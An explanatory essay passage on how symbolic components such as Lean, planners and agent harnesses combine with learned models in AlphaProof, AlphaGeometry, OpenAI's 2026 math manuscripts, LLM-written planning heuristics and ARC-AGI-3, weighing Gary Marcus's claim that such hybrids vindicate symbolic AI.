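| Engine with points proposed by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the trained model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

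The last four rows of the table use the same engine, so they allow a direct comparison of hand-written heuristics with learned ones. The engine solved 14 problems alone, 18 with the hand-written heuristics, and 25 with the trained model. It also generated all the model's training data. AlphaGeometry therefore supports using a hand-written formalism but counts against hand-written heuristics.

The system is also narrow. People had to translate each problem into a special language, which could express only about three-quarters of the Olympiad's geometry problems. Using the system in another branch of mathematics would have required a different engine.

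### AlphaProof and Lean

Lean is a formal language that can express nearly all of mathematics. A user states a theorem in Lean and proves it with commands called tactics. One tactic, for example, splits the proof of a claim about every whole number into a proof that it holds for 0 and a proof that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. When the proof is complete, a small program called the kernel checks every step. As long as the kernel is sound, people can trust a proof without trusting the person or program that wrote it.

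DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to write proofs in Lean. A neural network takes what remains to be proved as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search tries the promising tactics first, much as AlphaZero searches chess moves. Lean carries out each tactic or rejects it, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed. To supply practice problems, a language model translated about a million math problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

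Avigad reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, and the combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

Avigad also mentions a debate over whether a system needs anything like Lean to become good at mathematics. Five months after he wrote, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a language model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the contest's time limit. A learned system can therefore solve Olympiad problems without a symbolic checker, although a checker is helpful for training the system and for trusting its proofs.

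### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

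Lean seems to have played a smaller part in finding these results than it did in AlphaProof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model worked for 88 hours on the solution for an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and then for 17 hours on formalising and verifying it. More than half of the main results in October had no Lean proof.

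OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worried about the ones without Lean proofs.

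Learned reviewers are only a partial remedy. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on language models. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, a repaired proof passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex before OSVerify found a fatal error in it. Lean's kernel would reject a faulty step of this sort, which a learned reviewer can miss.

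But the kernel checks only what someone wrote in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression is 1. When they asked the model to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The kernel accepted the Lean proof, but that was no reason to trust the original proof.

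Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of one function to control another, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. A later estimate differs in both its statement and argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

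The label "Lean" can also mean that less than the main theorem was formally checked. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside survey of the October release, lists one family in which the checked statement covers only a symmetric special case. In another family, it found Lean files for only four of nine manuscripts, and those files proved supporting lemmas. The survey recorded what the files appeared to contain but did not compile them.

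Someone therefore has to compare each formal statement with the intended one. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that does part of it. LeanTrail uses ordinary code to check whether Lean has proved a statement, and a language model to judge whether the statement matches the paper. A mistake by the model can cause LeanTrail to mislabel the match, but not to report an unproved statement as proved.

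On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the limits of symbolic search. It holds that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, in less than exponential time. The Lean proof is public, and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result, though Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that they have not certified it. Even if the result is right, subexponential time can be enormous. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables. The combinatorial explosion would be slower than most researchers believed, but programs would still need heuristics.

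### Heuristics written by a language model

Classical planning, like mathematics, has an unusually good checker. A planner takes the starting state of a small, fully known world, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, so the planner can first explore the states that seem closest. A bad heuristic slows the search, but it cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner applies only legal actions.

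People have designed good heuristics that work for any kind of planning problem. One of the best known, FF, is calculated as if actions never undid anything. It fails badly in a domain called Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and uses each one to tighten a single nut. Under FF's assumption, one spanner appears to be enough for all the nuts, so the agent may walk past spanners it needs.

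A specialist could write a better heuristic for each domain, but that takes skill and time. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used language models to write the heuristics instead. For each domain, they sent a model the same request 25 times, and each time it returned a heuristic written in Python. The request included the domain's rules, two example problems, hand-written heuristics for two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They ran each of the 25 heuristics on training problems, kept the one that solved the most, and added it to Pyperplan, a simple planner that they otherwise left unchanged.

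They tested the chosen heuristics on 90 new problems in each of eight domains. These were often far larger than the training problems, with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most 29 in training. The table compares the heuristics by DeepSeek R1, the best of the models, with FF in the same planner and with the best hand-designed heuristic they tried in Fast Downward, a much faster planner:

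| Domain | FF, simple planner | Best hand-designed, fast planner | DeepSeek R1, simple planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 59 |
| Total of 720 | 243 | 324 | 373 |

R1's lead comes from Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport. Its Spanner heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners, a shortage that FF does not account for. R1 did worse than the hand-designed heuristic in four domains. A statistical method that learns a heuristic for each domain solved 371 problems in the fast planner, so R1 did about as well as the best learned alternative.

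The hand-designed heuristics had to work in every domain, while R1 wrote a new one for each. Corrêa and colleagues did not pay specialists to write one for each domain too, and specialists might well have done better than R1. In Blocksworld, for example, a specialist could use the fact that taking down every stack and then building the required ones never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. The experiment therefore shows that a model can do specialised work to a tolerable standard, for about 77 cents per domain in R1's case. This matters because the builders of expert systems had to pay for such work again in every new subject.

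EURISKO was an earlier attempt to produce heuristics automatically, but Lenat had to remove the bad ones every morning. Here, an automatic test removed the 8.5 per cent of R1's heuristics that crashed on every training problem. People still wrote the planner, the rules of each domain and the training problems, and they cannot write all of these in advance for tasks they do not foresee.

### The program around an agent

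A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent, which can act over many steps, developers put the model inside a hand-written program called a scaffold or harness:

1. The program assembles the instructions, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads this text and writes a request, such as to run some code or press a button in a game.
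3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. When the record becomes too long for the model to read at once, the program shortens it.

The last step can matter a lot. Suppose each turn of a game adds 4,000 tokens (pieces of words or symbols), and the model can read 200,000 at once. After 50 turns, the program has to leave something out. If it drops the oldest turns, it may lose the record of what a button does, and the model may have to test the button again. A developer might instead write a rule that makes the model summarise all but the last ten turns once the record passes 150,000 tokens. Developers adjust these numbers by trial and error, so the rule is a tuned heuristic in the old sense.

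ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of such programs because its games come without instructions, so players have to discover the controls and the goal by acting. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can read.

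A defender of symbolic AI can point out that the same model went from failing more than a third of the test to failing almost none of it when only the surrounding program changed. Researchers on cognitive architectures such as Soar have spent decades studying programs like this, which decide what to store, what to retrieve and when to act.

The scores could also be explained by what the model had learned. Neither harness was written to solve a particular game, so the model had to work out the rules of each one. GPT-3 would almost certainly make no progress, even in the better harness. The features that made the difference may themselves depend on learning, if the model writes its own summaries or OpenAI trained it to work with them. Separating the contributions of the harness and the model would require running several models, old and new, in both harnesses. If every model improved by a similar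 amount, the improvement would be due mostly to the harness, but if only the newest ones improved, it would be due mostly to what they had learned.

Whichever explanation is right, 62.7 per cent is the better figure for comparing models, while 99.9 per cent better indicates what a complete system could do on this test.

### Marcus's claim of vindication

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need symbolic parts, and he regards systems like these as proof. In July 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated the hybrid approach, because both did better when they could run code. According to Scientific American, he presents the dispute as a philosophical battle that is now going his way.

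There is a good case against the view that symbols are useless, since Lean can give a guarantee that no language model can. Platzer lists similar combinations in control engineering, where a theorem prover establishes which actions are safe and a learned controller chooses among them. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. Once someone has proved that the car is safe at any greater distance from an obstacle, the network can control it without restriction until it gets that close, when the system applies the brakes. Testing the network alone could provide only statistical confidence that the car is safe.

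Symbolic parts can also reduce how much data a system needs. The MIT-trained researcher Jiayuan Mao combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether one is behind another. She told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a pure network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while her combined system needed a tenth as many.

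These systems are harder to see as a vindication of the early builders. People wrote AlphaGeometry's rules, Lean's kernel and the planner's search, but learned models took over the choice of what to try next. They did better than hand-written heuristics where Trinh's and Corrêa's teams compared the two. Agents are a partial exception because people still tune the rules in their harnesses, but those rules manage text and tools and contain almost nothing about any particular subject.

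The claim of vindication also depends on how broadly one defines "symbolic". Every neural network runs on ordinary code, so if any use of code counts, no AI system could be evidence against Marcus. His own description of neurosymbolic AI as "a very large universe" has the same problem. A stricter claim is that reasoning requires symbolic parts. Walid Saba defends something like this in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argues that a network trained on arithmetic and given 3 × (5 + 2) finds similar calculations, while a program that contains the rules of addition and multiplication can work out any calculation of this kind. He concludes that language models will never plan or reason well, and cites two OpenAI models that failed a sliding-tile puzzle.

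Saba's "never" was too strong, as newer models than those he tested reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad working in plain English. His example still shows why a model should use a calculator for long sums, since a calculator uses less computation and doesn't make arithmetic errors. Sutton, whose bitter lesson favours general methods, told *Nature* in the same article that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". AlphaGeometry is a counterexample to Sutton's view on a narrow task, though a more general model equalled such systems a year later.

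### If AI writes the symbolic system

A language model given a sliding-tile puzzle can now write and run a short search program, which is symbolic but not written by a person. Some participants in recent discussions of AI have proposed that AI could also write very large symbolic systems, with all the rules and exceptions that people never had time to enter. Mao similarly hopes for systems that "invent their own symbolic representation and symbolic algorithms".

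This would remove the limit imposed by human labour. Cyc's staff took about 2,000 person-years to reach 30 million assertions. A model that wrote one assertion a second would need 347 days, and a thousand copies would need a little over eight hours. Revision would also take little work, so the upkeep that threatened XCON would no longer be a limit.

Cheap labour would also make it feasible to find some designs. In the example of 100 design choices, one team would need 8,600 years to try every set of five changes, while a million copies would need about three days. But if the next improvement required ten changes at once, the million copies would need almost 2,000 years to try all 1.7 × 10^13 sets. Like people, they would do better if they understood why the program failed, but the builders would still have no guarantee that a route to a general design exists.

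The copies would also need a way to tell good rules from bad ones. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that assumptions about birds or hospitals are true. When Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about touching a blue object in Paris, its answer impressed Cyc's team until they noticed that it had the date touching the object. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but nobody could check 30 million assertions by hand, and OpenAI's manuscripts show that plausible mismatches still go unnoticed.

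Critics of the proposal doubt that logic suits raw perceptual data at all. A high-resolution photograph is about 25 million numbers, and nobody knows how to write readable rules that count the bicycles in it. They suspect that any program able to do so would be a neural network, a huge array of numbers with no clear meaning. Defenders reply that explicit rules can be far better where data are scarce. Newton's laws predict planets' positions from a few observations, while a network might need thousands. AI might also find a formalism that handles vague categories better than classical logic does.

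If the proposal worked, an AI would write a symbolic system that people could perhaps inspect and run with little computing power. To write it, the AI would need to understand a vast range of subjects and foresee how the system's rules would interact, and it would have acquired most of that ability by learning.
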